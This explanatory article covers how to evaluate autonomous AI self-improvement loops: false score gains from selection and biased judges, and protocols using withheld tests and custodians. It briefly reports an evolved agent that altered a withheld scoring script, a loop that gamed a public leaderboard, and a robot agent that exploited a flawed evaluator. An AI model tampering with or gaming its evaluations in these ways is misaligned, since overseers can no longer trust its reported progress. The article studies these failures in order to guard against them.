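# Evaluating Autonomous AI Research and Development: Withheld Tests, Compute, Human Input and Disclosure

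## What is an autonomous self-improving AI process, and what can be claimed about one?

Research and development in artificial intelligence, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, divides this work roughly between research scientists and research engineers. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running and fix what breaks. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. An autonomous self-improving AI process would be one in which AI systems did the work repeatedly without people, with each round building on the improvements from earlier rounds.

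The idea goes back to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any human could design even cleverer machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

Some observers see the current use of AI in AI research as the early stage of such a feedback loop. Others, as Toner and colleagues report, find it about as remarkable as the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what the loop consists of and what people claim about it.

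### One round of the loop

An improvement loop is a repeated process that proposes changes to an AI system, scores them and keeps some. In an invented example, a laboratory has a small language model and a program that trains it. The program is a few hundred lines of code that set the model's design, the order of the training data and the speed of learning. One training run takes an hour on one chip. The laboratory wants a program that produces a better model in the same time, and it gives the job to an agent, which is a large language model that can read files, write and run code, and act on the results.

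At the start of a round, the agent reads the current training program and its own notes on earlier attempts. It then proposes an edit, such as making the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model) fall more slowly. It runs the edited program for an hour, and a marking script tests the new model on 500 questions. The share of correct answers is the development score. If the edited program scores higher than the current one, it replaces the current one, a step called promotion. Otherwise the edit is discarded, and a line about it is added to the notes. The next round starts with the program that was kept and the longer notes, and uses the same 500 questions.

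The agent, meaning the large model and the standing instructions it works under, is the improver. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, put the same anatomy into symbols. They write S(t) for the current system at round *t*, I(t) for the improver and J(t) for the judge, which in the example is the marking script with its 500 questions. Every edit that I(t) puts forward is a candidate *c*. J(t) marks it, the mark is the development score r(c), and the promotion rule then settles whether *c* takes the place of S(t). Alongside r(c) they define u(c), the quantity that a claim of improvement is really about: the expected score of *c* over the whole range of relevant tasks, at a fixed evaluation budget. The two are related by

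r(c) = u(c) + e(c),

where e(c) is the error of the development score. Nobody observes u directly. In the example it would be the model's success on every question of the relevant kind, and the laboratory sees only 500 of them.

An audit is a second estimate of u, made independently of the loop's choices. It needs a withheld test, made up of tasks that were not used to choose an edit, a setting or a checkpoint (a saved version of the model). It also needs a grader that does not share the development judge's systematic mistakes, so new questions marked by the same faulty script are not enough.

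### What a change can reach

Chen, Zhu and Zheng separate four kinds of change, all of which could occur in the example. If the agent corrects a typing error in its edit before the run, it improves a single answer and nothing carries over. Promoted edits and notes do carry over, so they change the retained state, which in other systems may be model weights, prompts, memory or tools. If the agent rewrites its own standing instructions so that it always tries a ten-minute run before a full one, it changes the improver. If it replaces some of the 500 questions or alters the marking script, it changes the evaluator. Old and new development scores are then no longer comparable, and a rising curve may reflect only an easier test.

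A self-improvement loop routinely updates many of its parts, so it can be hard to tell when the improver itself has changed. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which classifies self-improving robot systems, reserves the term "meta-level update" for a change to the improvement mechanism itself, such as its objective, update rule or selection criterion, that the system retains for later improvement. On this reading, a new line in the agent's notes is part of the loop's normal operation, but a new permanent rule for choosing edits changes the improver, possibly for the worse.

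*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, bases its main distinction on whether the evaluator is fixed. "Bounded self-refinement" improves a system against a fixed external evaluator. "Open-ended" recursive self-improvement changes both the system and the criteria or mechanisms of improvement, with no fixed external standard. Nearly all the work surveyed is bounded, and so is the training-program example as long as the agent doesn't change the questions.

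### Where the people are

People may be heavily involved in some steps of a self-improvement loop and absent from others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, therefore requires anyone who speaks of autonomous self-improvement to specify how much humans are involved and at which steps. Here is what that would look like for the invented loop.

| Step | In the example | Under full autonomy |
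|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | The laboratory asks for a better model from one hour of training | The AI decides which system to improve, and in what respect |
| Supplying the means | People provide the chip, the data and the first program | The AI allocates the available computing time and finds or makes the data |
| Proposing changes | The agent chooses its edits | The same |
| Running them | An engineer restarts jobs that crash | The AI notices failures and repairs them |
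| Scoring | People wrote the questions and the marking script | The AI builds the test and checks that it fits the goal |
| Promotion | A fixed rule, which people wrote, compares two scores | The AI decides what replaces what, with no human review |
| Stopping | People end the run after 30 rounds | The AI judges when another round is not worth its cost |
| Use of the result | A person decides whether to adopt the program | The AI puts it into service |

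The engineer's restart is a human intervention, meaning any human act after the start of a run that changes what the loop does, keeps or reports. The questions and the promotion rule are also human work, but they came before the start. A loop can therefore run without any intervention even if people decided most of what matters about it in advance.

Real experiments similarly automate some steps and leave others to people. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each took the same base model and post-trained it for six days. Post-training is the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. No person selected the data or wrote the training code, but the agents did not choose the base model, the time allowed or the 20 benchmarks that followed, and human participants compared the finished models' answers side by side. Setting the goal is perhaps the hardest step to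 hand over. Der Spiegel (2026) reports the view that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would break that into tasks itself, whereas people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

Several scales reduce all this to a grade. Chen, Wang and Qu grade a process by who validates its improvements. In a "human-in-the-loop" process, a person reviews every change; in a "human-on-the-loop" process, an automatic signal validates changes while people audit outcomes and control deployment; in a "closed loop", nobody reviews anything. The training-program example belongs in the middle grade. The research organisation Epoch AI has a finer scale, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where the AI finds a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution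 and deploys it with no human involved. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction; at AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Epoch AI also splits AI R&D into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Grading each phase separately is more informative than grading the whole process, since a loop that is at AL4 for running experiments may be near AL0 for deciding which experiments are worth running.

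Sources differ on how much autonomy self-improvement requires. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires only that human direction be limited, not that the system be independent of human infrastructure. This lower standard seems right for judging a given loop, because an agent running on chips that people supply can still become better at finding edits. Bentley's condition is relevant to how long such a process could continue before it reached something it could not change.

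### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI improving AI in a way that makes the improved system better at making further improvements. Usage departs from this core meaning in two ways.

One difference between definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is how much human involvement they allow. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that the leading laboratories disagree. Some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve the term for AI that does the work fully autonomously. Under the broader definition, RSI is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the same article that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. OpenAI's definition, as given by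 Help Net Security, is only a little stricter and requires that AI help to develop more capable systems that can contribute to further advances. Anthropic's is much narrower, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, and requires a model that fully autonomously builds its successor. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) similarly describes an AI system that designs and creates a better one, which then does the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes both partial and full autonomy by defining RSI as AI facilitating its own research and development, and it treats full autonomy as the case in which progress is particularly likely to become explosive.

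The other concerns what has to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the strict sense to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who required an increase in the system's capacity to improve, not just in its performance on tasks. Many engineers now use the term more loosely. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that in work on software agents it covers loops that improve an external artifact, such as a set of prompts, while the model stays frozen. "Self" is also used loosely. Among 90 studies that describe their own loops as RSI, Chen, Zhu and Zheng counted 52 that modify part of the system running the loop, 25 that modify a component the system later uses, and 13 that improve a separate target.

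The training-program example is in that last group. Its agent improves another model but not itself, so the loop is not recursive in the strict sense, and removing every remaining person would not make it recursive. A laboratory full of people could run a strictly recursive process if the tools it built each year made it better at building the next year's tools. Evidence that a loop is autonomous is therefore not evidence that it is recursive, or the reverse. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* summarises a five-level scale by Duan and colleagues that combines autonomy and recursion, rising from executing improvements to improving the improvement process. A single scale is convenient for a road map, but it can hide which of the two has changed.

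### Five claims

When the laboratory's loop has finished, its developers may announce that it works. Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish five things they could mean.

The product claim is that the final system is better than the first, meaning that u is higher for the last training program than for the original. The other four are process claims, which concern the loop. Accumulation means that audited performance rises across the retained rounds. Repeatability means that the loop produces gains again when someone reruns it from the same start. An improver gain means that a later improver improves a given system more than an earlier one does with the same budget. Compounding means that improver gains grow.

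The product claim does not imply any of the process claims. Suppose two hypothetical loops start from the same training program, and an audit measures the percentage of correct answers on a withheld test precisely enough that a two-point difference is not due to chance.

| Loop | Start | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 30 | Three reruns, at round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fix | 40 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46, 45, 46 |
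| Slow climb | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 40, 41, 40 |

Both loops raise the score by six points, from 40 to 46. In the single-fix loop, the agent found early on that the learning rate was ten times too low, and its later promotions added nothing. Any competent agent would find that fault, so the gain is repeatable, but it does not accumulate. The slow-climb loop did accumulate gains, but they all depended on one unusual edit in the second round that no rerun reproduced. If a developer published only the two scores, readers could not tell the loops apart.

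Neither loop shows an improver gain, because the agent worked under the same instructions throughout. The claims of product, accumulation and repeatability can still all be true of a loop with a fixed improver, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that many useful systems are of this kind.

If the agent rewrites its own instructions at round 15, and the audited score rises by one point before the rewrite and by five points after it, the new instructions may not be the cause. The training program had also changed by round 15, and it may have become easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give a numerical example in which systems A and B both score zero, and any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, their gains differ by 0.7 although the two improvers are equally good. Separating the explanations requires a same-start comparison, in which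 both improvers work on the same system with a matched budget. Scores can also understate how much the agent has improved. If the small model is already close to the best that an hour of training allows, the agent may become a much better researcher while the scores hardly move.

Compounding is a stronger claim, because it requires the improver's gains to grow over successive rounds. It would be shown over thirty rounds if, from a common start and at equal cost, the round-10 agent beat the original agent by one point, the round-20 agent beat the round-10 agent by two, and the round-30 agent beat the round-20 agent by four. Steps of one, one and one would still be real improver gains, but they would not be compounding. Speed is easily mistaken for compounding. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the reporters of the Los Angeles Times article that development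 gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much more quickly than people. He may well be right, but the pace can rise in this way even if the improver never gets more out of a round than it did at the start.

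## Why can a loop's score rise when the system has not improved?

A development score r(c) combines true performance u(c) with an error e(c), so a loop that promotes the highest score selects for errors that raise the score as well as for true performance. The score can therefore rise while u(c) stays the same or even falls.

### Picking the luckiest score

Suppose the agent in the training-program example has run out of useful ideas, and every edit now produces a model exactly as good as the current one. The models still differ slightly in which questions they happen to get right, so their scores scatter around the same true value. Eventually an edit scores higher than the current model by luck and is promoted. Later edits must beat that lucky score, which is harder, but one will with enough attempts.

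Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out what such a "null loop" would report. They assume that the loop scores the starting system and N proposals on a fixed development set and accepts any proposal that scores higher than the current system. They also assume that every proposal is exactly as good as the starting system, and that the scoring errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution with standard deviation σ.

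Under these assumptions the current system is always the one with the highest score so far. Proposal number *i* gets in only if it has the highest of *i* + 1 scores. Each of those scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1/(*i* + 1), and the expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

This comes to about 2.9 for 25 proposals and 4.2 for 99. The final system has the highest of all N + 1 scores, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected false gain is

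σ × m(N + 1),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws it is 2.51.

Suppose the development test has 200 yes-or-no questions and the model gets half of them right. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.54 percentage points. After 99 useless proposals, the expected false gain is 3.54 × 2.51, or about 8.9 points. The developer would see about four promotions and a score that had risen from 50% to 59%, which looks like ordinary progress.

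| Useless proposals | Expected promotions | False gain with 200 questions | False gain with 800 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 7.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 8.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 11.5 points | 5.7 points |

Using four times as many test questions halves the false gain, while trying ten times as many proposals adds less than three points to it. The size of the test therefore affects the false gain much more than the length of the run does. In an audit of the same null loop, the expected gain would be zero, provided that the audit's errors average zero for whichever system the loop selects.

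*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system of agents that carry out post-training research, provides evidence of this kind of luck. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 23 of the system's best candidates were evaluated again with new random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. In 19 of the 23 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. If the first scores had been no luckier than the rest, about half would have been higher, and a split this uneven would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The count shows that the first scores tended to be too high but not by how much, so the candidates may still have been real improvements, though smaller than they first appeared.

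### When candidates share their luck

The assumption of independent errors rarely holds, because all the candidates answer the same questions. If the 200 questions happen to be easy, every score rises together, so only luck that the candidates do not share can produce a false gain. When every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the expected false gain shrinks to σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(N + 1). In the example, a correlation of 0.75 means that any two candidates disagree on about 25 of the 200 questions, and it reduces the expected false gain from 8.9 points to 4.4. A shift common to all the scores does not change which is highest, so the expected number of promotions stays at 4.2 unless the correlation is perfect, in which case there are none.

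A different kind of dependence between candidates makes the false gain larger. Suppose that each edit reverses the model's answer to one question, picked at random, and changes nothing else. The loop keeps the edit if the old answer was wrong, because the score rises, and discards it otherwise. Each new candidate therefore starts with all the lucky reversals kept so far. After 99 edits the expected score is nearly 70%, a false gain of almost 20 points, and after 1,000 edits it is above 99%. The model's accuracy on new questions is still 50%. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore offer their null-loop figure as a reference point, not as a limit on how large the false gain can be.

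Experiments can show where real loops fall between these cases. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model was given its current instruction and a few failures, and wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best version if it scored higher than the current one on a fixed selection set. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used. With 16 questions in the selection set, the loop's final score exceeded accuracy on the 600 questions by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and the task. With 256 questions, it did so by 1 to 5 points.

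Most proposals in these loops were harmful, which the null loop does not account for. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version. A harmful change can still be promoted. A candidate that is truly worse by one standard error of the comparison will look better about one time in six, and in those cases it will appear better by half a standard error on average. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the reported score in loops with 16 selection questions rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a fall too small to distinguish from zero.

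The problem was just as visible when the loop started from a good instruction and had little room to improve. With 16 selection questions, the reported gains for a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but its accuracy on the withheld questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

Reusing the same questions also limited false gains, through an effect Hu and Tang call "lock-in". Once a lucky version is in place, a later candidate that does not inherit its luck is unlikely to beat it. In the 16-question loops, when a candidate replaced a version that had itself been selected, its gain was overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in a model that assumed fresh questions each time. These loops were therefore less prone to false gains than the one-answer-at-a-time example. The data show less clearly whether lock-in also keeps out real improvements.

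Hu and Tang found the same optimistic bias in GEPA, a published program that improves prompts by having a language model reflect on failures. With 16 validation questions, its selection score implied an improvement of 18.8 points on the banking task, but the real improvement was 1.2 points. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this finding does not undermine them. However, a developer who judges progress by the optimizer's own log may be badly misled.

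### A falling gain is not always a false one

A large drop between development and withheld tasks can be wrongly blamed on selection. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, the code around a language model that manages its tools and its way of working. The agent bases some rewrites on the record of a single failed attempt and others on a comparison of records from different attempts. Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 programming tasks that guided the rewriting, which came from the Polyglot benchmark. With the scaffold then frozen, accuracy rose by 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, two benchmarks that the loop had not used.

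The 42-point gain on Polyglot shrank to 10 to 13 points on the two other benchmarks. Luck in selection cannot account for most of the 42 points. The run produced 24 edited versions, and by the null-loop arithmetic the best of 25 equally good agents would show a false gain of about 13 points on 60 tasks. The two other benchmarks also pose a different kind of problem, with larger bodies of code in which the agent must first find the fault. Liu and colleagues report that the full set of 225 Polyglot tasks confirmed the gain. The agent probably became much better at Polyglot and somewhat better at software work in general, though luck contributed an unknown amount to the 42-point gain.

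The comparison method in the same experiment, an earlier self-rewriting agent called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, is more concerning. It gained 27.1 points on the 60 Polyglot tasks used for development, but lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro and gained only 1.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Anyone who saw only the development score would have expected a far more useful agent. Both results come from few runs, so neither establishes how much of a development gain normally carries over to other benchmarks.

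### A final grader with the same bias

New questions remove the luck that the loop collected on the old ones, but not the systematic mistakes that a final grader may share with the development judge. Chen, Zhu and Zheng split the development error into a systematic bias b(c), such as a preference for long or plausible answers, and random noise. They write the error of the audit as λb(c) plus noise of its own. The coefficient λ expresses how far the final grader shares the judge's bias: it is 0 if the grader's errors are unrelated to that bias, and 1 if the grader is the same judge used in the same way. If the audit's own noise averages zero for every system that the loop might select, then

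expected audited gain − expected true gain = λ × expected rise in b from the first system to the last.

A constant bias b cancels in this comparison. But a loop rewards candidates for high scores from the judge, whether or not they are better, so b tends to rise as the loop runs. Adding more questions would reduce noise but not this error.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained to produce more answers like those it had accepted. Zhou separately checked for exact matches with the known answers and kept the results out of the training. Over three runs, the share of answers that the model accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that was correct stayed at about 0.20.

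In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's approval. The gap between approval and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about three points. The inflation therefore came from training against the judge, not from the training method itself.

Using a judge from another developer would probably not have prevented the false rise in score. Zhou tested such judges on the answers from one of the three runs, and the published error rates allow a rough estimate of how many answers they would have accepted. A Llama judge would have accepted about 54% before training and 58% after, and a Gemma judge about 81% before and 93% after. Since true accuracy had not improved, these rises imply a λ of roughly 0.25 for Llama and 0.6 for Gemma. A panel that accepted an answer only when judges from three model families all agreed still passed 55% of the wrong answers.

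Changing the judge's procedure did make a difference. When the same Qwen model had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to about 1%. So λ depends on the procedure as well as the model, and using a different brand of judge is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence.

Zhou's headline case is extreme by design, because the answer format suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. A judge can overrate only wrong answers, so the gap between its pass rate and the model's true accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason step by step and got 76 to 88% of problems right, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Scores can therefore be inflated most on tasks that the system mostly fails, which are also the tasks where a developer would most like to see improvement.

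Graders other than language models can also be biased. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) reports on a loop in which a coding agent tried to give a robot new skills. In each round, the loop ran the robot, judged every step of the task and grouped the failures, and then the agent proposed a fix. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that the loop accepted a change only if it passed replays, paired trials in fresh scenes and a withheld task. Skills repeatedly passed these checks, but the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds.

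One reason was the test for whether the arm had reached an object. The evaluator counted an object as reached when the arm touched the surface of an imaginary sphere around it, so the agent learned to stop the arm there. New scenes cannot expose this fault if the same evaluator scores them, since the arm can stop at the edge of the sphere in any room. But when people corrected an evaluator so that it reported that no camera could see the target, the agent responded by building a skill for looking around. The evaluator's quality therefore limited both what the loop could achieve and how much its scores meant.

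### A loop that changes its own judge

So far the judge has stayed the same from start to finish. When the loop changes the questions as well, the score can rise a long way for that reason alone. Suppose the model in the training-program example answers 250 of the 500 questions correctly, and the agent replaces 50 of those it gets wrong with 50 that it gets right. The score goes from 50% to 60% although nobody has touched the model. In symbols, the change in score from round 0 to round *t* is

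[u(S(t)) − u(S(0))] + [e(t) − e(0)],

where e(0) is the error of the first judge on the first system, and e(t) that of the later judge on the later system. With a fixed judge, the second bracket contains luck and any growth in bias. With a changing judge it also contains the change of standard, and the scores alone give no way of separating these from real improvement.

There are still good reasons to change an evaluator. The robot's evaluators needed repair, and a test that every candidate passes can no longer help a search choose between them. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore evolves the evaluators along with the agents. The run is divided into epochs, and within each epoch one frozen evaluator grades every agent, so the scores are comparable. During the epoch the system also develops rival evaluators and tests them against a withheld set of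 cases with known answers, so the case for a replacement does not rest only on the approval of the system it will grade.

The paper-writing agents' acceptance rate with a panel of reviewers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. But, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out, the panels that scored the paper-writing and proof-writing agents included the system's own evolved reviewer or grader. The evolved proof-writer beat a human-engineered baseline when that grader was on the panel, but when it was not, the two scored about the same (4.03 for the proof-writer and 4.08 for the baseline).

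The lead that disappeared under the other graders could have come from a bias that the proof-writer and its grader developed together, or the evolved grader may have recognised merits that the others missed. Checking the graders against known answers does not settle which explanation is right, because a grader can do well on those cases and still misjudge the new kinds of proof that the loop produces. Reporting the scores from both the evolved grader and the others at least shows readers how much the result depends on the system's own grading.

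### Does the good record of human contests carry over?

Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite two studies from 2019 that found less overfitting from reusing a test than worst-case theory predicts. For years, machine-learning researchers had compared image classifiers on the same photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and kept the methods that scored well. Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure. Existing classifiers scored lower on it, but those that had led on the old photographs generally led on the new ones too. Roelofs and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the data and a different part decides the final ranking. They found little sign that entrants had adapted to the first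 part.

This evidence is still relevant to an automated agent that can make thousands of attempts, because the number of attempts alone has a modest effect, as the null loop shows. The evidence is reassuring largely because the test is large. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 photographs, and for a classifier that is right 75% of the time, the best of 10,000 equally good entries would have an expected false gain of only about 0.7 points. With 10,000 entries on a test of 200 yes-or-no questions at 50% accuracy, the expected false gain would be 13.6 points. The ImageNet figure is lower still if the classifiers make many of the same mistakes, because chance then affects their scores in similar ways.

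An automated loop scored on a large test might therefore fare well too, and Hu and Tang provide some support for this. In a longer run of GEPA on two tasks, scores on 16 validation questions overstated the gain by 26.5 and 18.8 points, while the errors with 256 questions were −1.9 and 3.7 points. But the 256-question run had collected only nine candidate programs, compared with about ninety in the 16-question run. The experiments also dealt with short written instructions, which have little room to store the answers to a test. Hu and Tang did not study agents that write code, so their results are not direct evidence about thousands of attempts by such agents.

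An agent that edits code has more ways to fit a test than a contestant who submits predictions a few times a day. It may see which questions failed and write a special rule for each. This is close to the example in which every edit corrects one answer. The agent may also reach the scoring code. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that in a study of AIDE², a system that improves AI research agents, an evolved agent altered a withheld scoring script. They also describe A-Evolve-Training, an automated post-training loop that used a public leaderboard as part of its feedback. Its development score reached record highs while the external target it was meant to improve did not change.

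Two cases cannot show how often this happens, but they are reason enough not to rely on the record of human contests when evaluating code-writing agents. That record is most likely to carry over where the test is large, the loop sees only a total score, and the agent can reach neither the questions nor the marking script. Even then, it is evidence only about reusing the questions. ImageNet and Kaggle scored entries against fixed answers, so their good record does not apply when the final grader shares the judge's bias or when the loop can rewrite the judge.

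## How can the final test be kept independent of the adaptive steps?

A final test is independent of the loop when nothing learned from its tasks has influenced the system it measures. The simplest way to achieve this is to withhold the tasks until the loop has ended and then use them once. Restricting access to the task files isn't enough, because information about the tasks can also reach the loop through the people who run it, the data it downloads and the scores it gets back.

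### A protocol for a single final test

In the training-program example, the laboratory starts by dividing its questions into three sets.

| Set | Questions | What the agent sees | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 500 | Questions, answers and its own failures | Finding ideas |
| Promotion | 2,000 | Only the decision to keep or discard an edit | Choosing the current program |
| Final | 2,000 | Nothing | Measuring the published gain |

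The final set, which is the withheld test, has to be separate from the promotion set because selection inflates promotion scores. Many developers use only two sets. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on the test set as common practice. One of its examples is RoBERTa, a 2019 language model whose developers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reported results on the same data. Under the protocol here, those results would be promotion scores. Questions written from the same passage should also go into the same set, or the final set will contain near-copies of questions the agent has studied.

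The second step is to write down the claim, the metric and the stopping rule before the first round. The laboratory might commit to the claim that, after 30 rounds, the last promoted program will produce a model whose accuracy on the final questions is at least two percentage points higher than that of the original program's model, averaged over five training runs of each. Without such a commitment, it could look at 20 measures afterwards and report the one that improved. If the measures were independent and nothing had really changed, at least one would pass a 5% significance test 64% of the time.

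The choice of tasks for the final set also depends on how the claim is worded. A claim about general research ability requires different kinds of tasks, not just more questions of the kind already used. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) therefore compares four versions of a research agent on benchmarks other than the one used for selection, including machine-learning competitions and weather forecasting.

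Third, the laboratory gives the final set to a custodian, a person or organisation that takes no part in the loop. The custodian keeps the tasks on machines the agent cannot reach, because telling the agent not to look at them is not enough. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark of 29 machine-learning research tasks from September 2026, is a working example. Agents have 24 hours for each task and can submit as often as they like. The benchmark's software takes a snapshot of each submission, grades it in a fresh, separate environment, and returns a validation score, any errors and the time left. Whenever the best validation score rises, the software also scores that submission on hidden tests, but never shows the agent the result.

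In one published run, the hidden score fell just after the best validation score rose. A researcher who can see all the hidden scores might be tempted to report the highest, which would turn the hidden test into another selection set. Bespoke Labs avoids this by always using the submission with the best validation score so far.

An AI system can also serve as the custodian. In *Scientist World* (2026), which turns published papers into test environments for AI research agents, an AI agent designs both a visible and a withheld part of each evaluation. The withheld part runs only when the agent under test signals that it has finished. Using different models to design the evaluation and to take it would be sensible, since an agent may be good at guessing what a copy of itself would test.

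The fourth step is to freeze the artifact. When the loop stops, the laboratory saves the last promoted program, its data and the versions of all the software it uses, and publishes a cryptographic hash of the files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same hash. Any later repair, even an innocent one, would therefore be detectable because the files would no longer match the published hash.

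Fifth, someone retrains the model from scratch on a clean machine, using only the frozen files. This removes anything the loop left in temporary storage or in the old model's weights, but not answers that the agent wrote into the program or the training data.

A stricter version is to have a fresh agent rebuild the system from a short description. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using agents built on Claude Opus. One agent searched for a good model, another summarised its method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a third rebuilt the model from only the summary and the training data. Across eight datasets, models rebuilt from 32-token summaries came within 5% of the original's validation performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Such a short summary can be enough because a few words can name an architecture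 or training method that the third agent already knows.

Bertran and colleagues then encouraged overfitting by giving the searching agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Rebuilding from a 128-token summary failed to reproduce the result at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. A failed rebuild is therefore a useful warning, though it can also mean that the summary left out something important. Because the overfitting here was blatant, the method would probably still miss the few points that ordinary selection adds by luck, so the laboratory still needs the final set.

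The custodian then scores both programs once, on all the training seeds fixed in advance, and the result is the average over those seeds. If repeated training runs of the same program vary with a standard deviation of one point, reporting the best of five instead would add about 1.2 points. A run may be repeated only if it crashed, under a rule written in advance. If the original and final models disagree on a fifth of the 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, which is small enough to make a six-point gain clear but not a one-point gain.

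Finally, the laboratory retires the questions from final testing, because knowing the score may affect how its researchers set up the next loop, even if they never see a question. The used questions can still serve as the next loop's promotion set.

### What to do when a test must be reused

Writing 2,000 new questions for every claim is expensive, and it may be impossible for tasks that take an expert several days. A laboratory that has to reuse a test can limit how much information each use gives the loop.

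*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the theory behind this. If a test's replies total *k* bits, there are at most 2^*k* possible sequences of replies, and each sequence leads the loop to particular systems. A test large enough to measure all of those systems accurately will also be accurate for the one the loop actually produces.

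The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed for machine-learning competitions, limits replies by ignoring small improvements. It works like this:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, say two percentage points.
2. The test scores each new submission in private.
3. If the score beats the last released score by more than the margin, the organiser releases it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
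4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score.

Suppose the released score is 50% and the margin is two points. A submission that scores 51.2% gets the reply "50%". One that scores 52.7% gets "52%", and a later one that scores 53.6% also gets "52%". This keeps the loop from using small gains that come from luck, but the drawback is that it also hides small real improvements. Because each increase is at least two points, the released score can rise at most 50 times, however many submissions the loop makes.

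Blum and Hardt prove that the released score stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far. For *n* test questions, *t* submissions and a margin η, the chance of an error larger than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × log(4t/η) + 1).

With the best choice of margin, the error shrinks roughly as the cube root of log(*n* × *t*)/*n*. This guarantee is strong because it holds even if the submitter deliberately tries to overfit. But under the formula, the test needs about 350,000 questions to keep the error within five points after 1,000 submissions, with 95% confidence.

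Blum and Hardt showed the danger with an attack that needs no skill. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes their majority answer to each question. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the combined answers appeared much better than chance, but they were right only half the time on 8,000 other labels. Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, releasing a score only if it beats the previous best by one standard error of the difference. Under this version, the upward bias in the score stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of that many random submissions.

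They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and the Ladder's rankings were almost the same as the official ones. The competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay mainly indicates that the Ladder does no harm in ordinary use.

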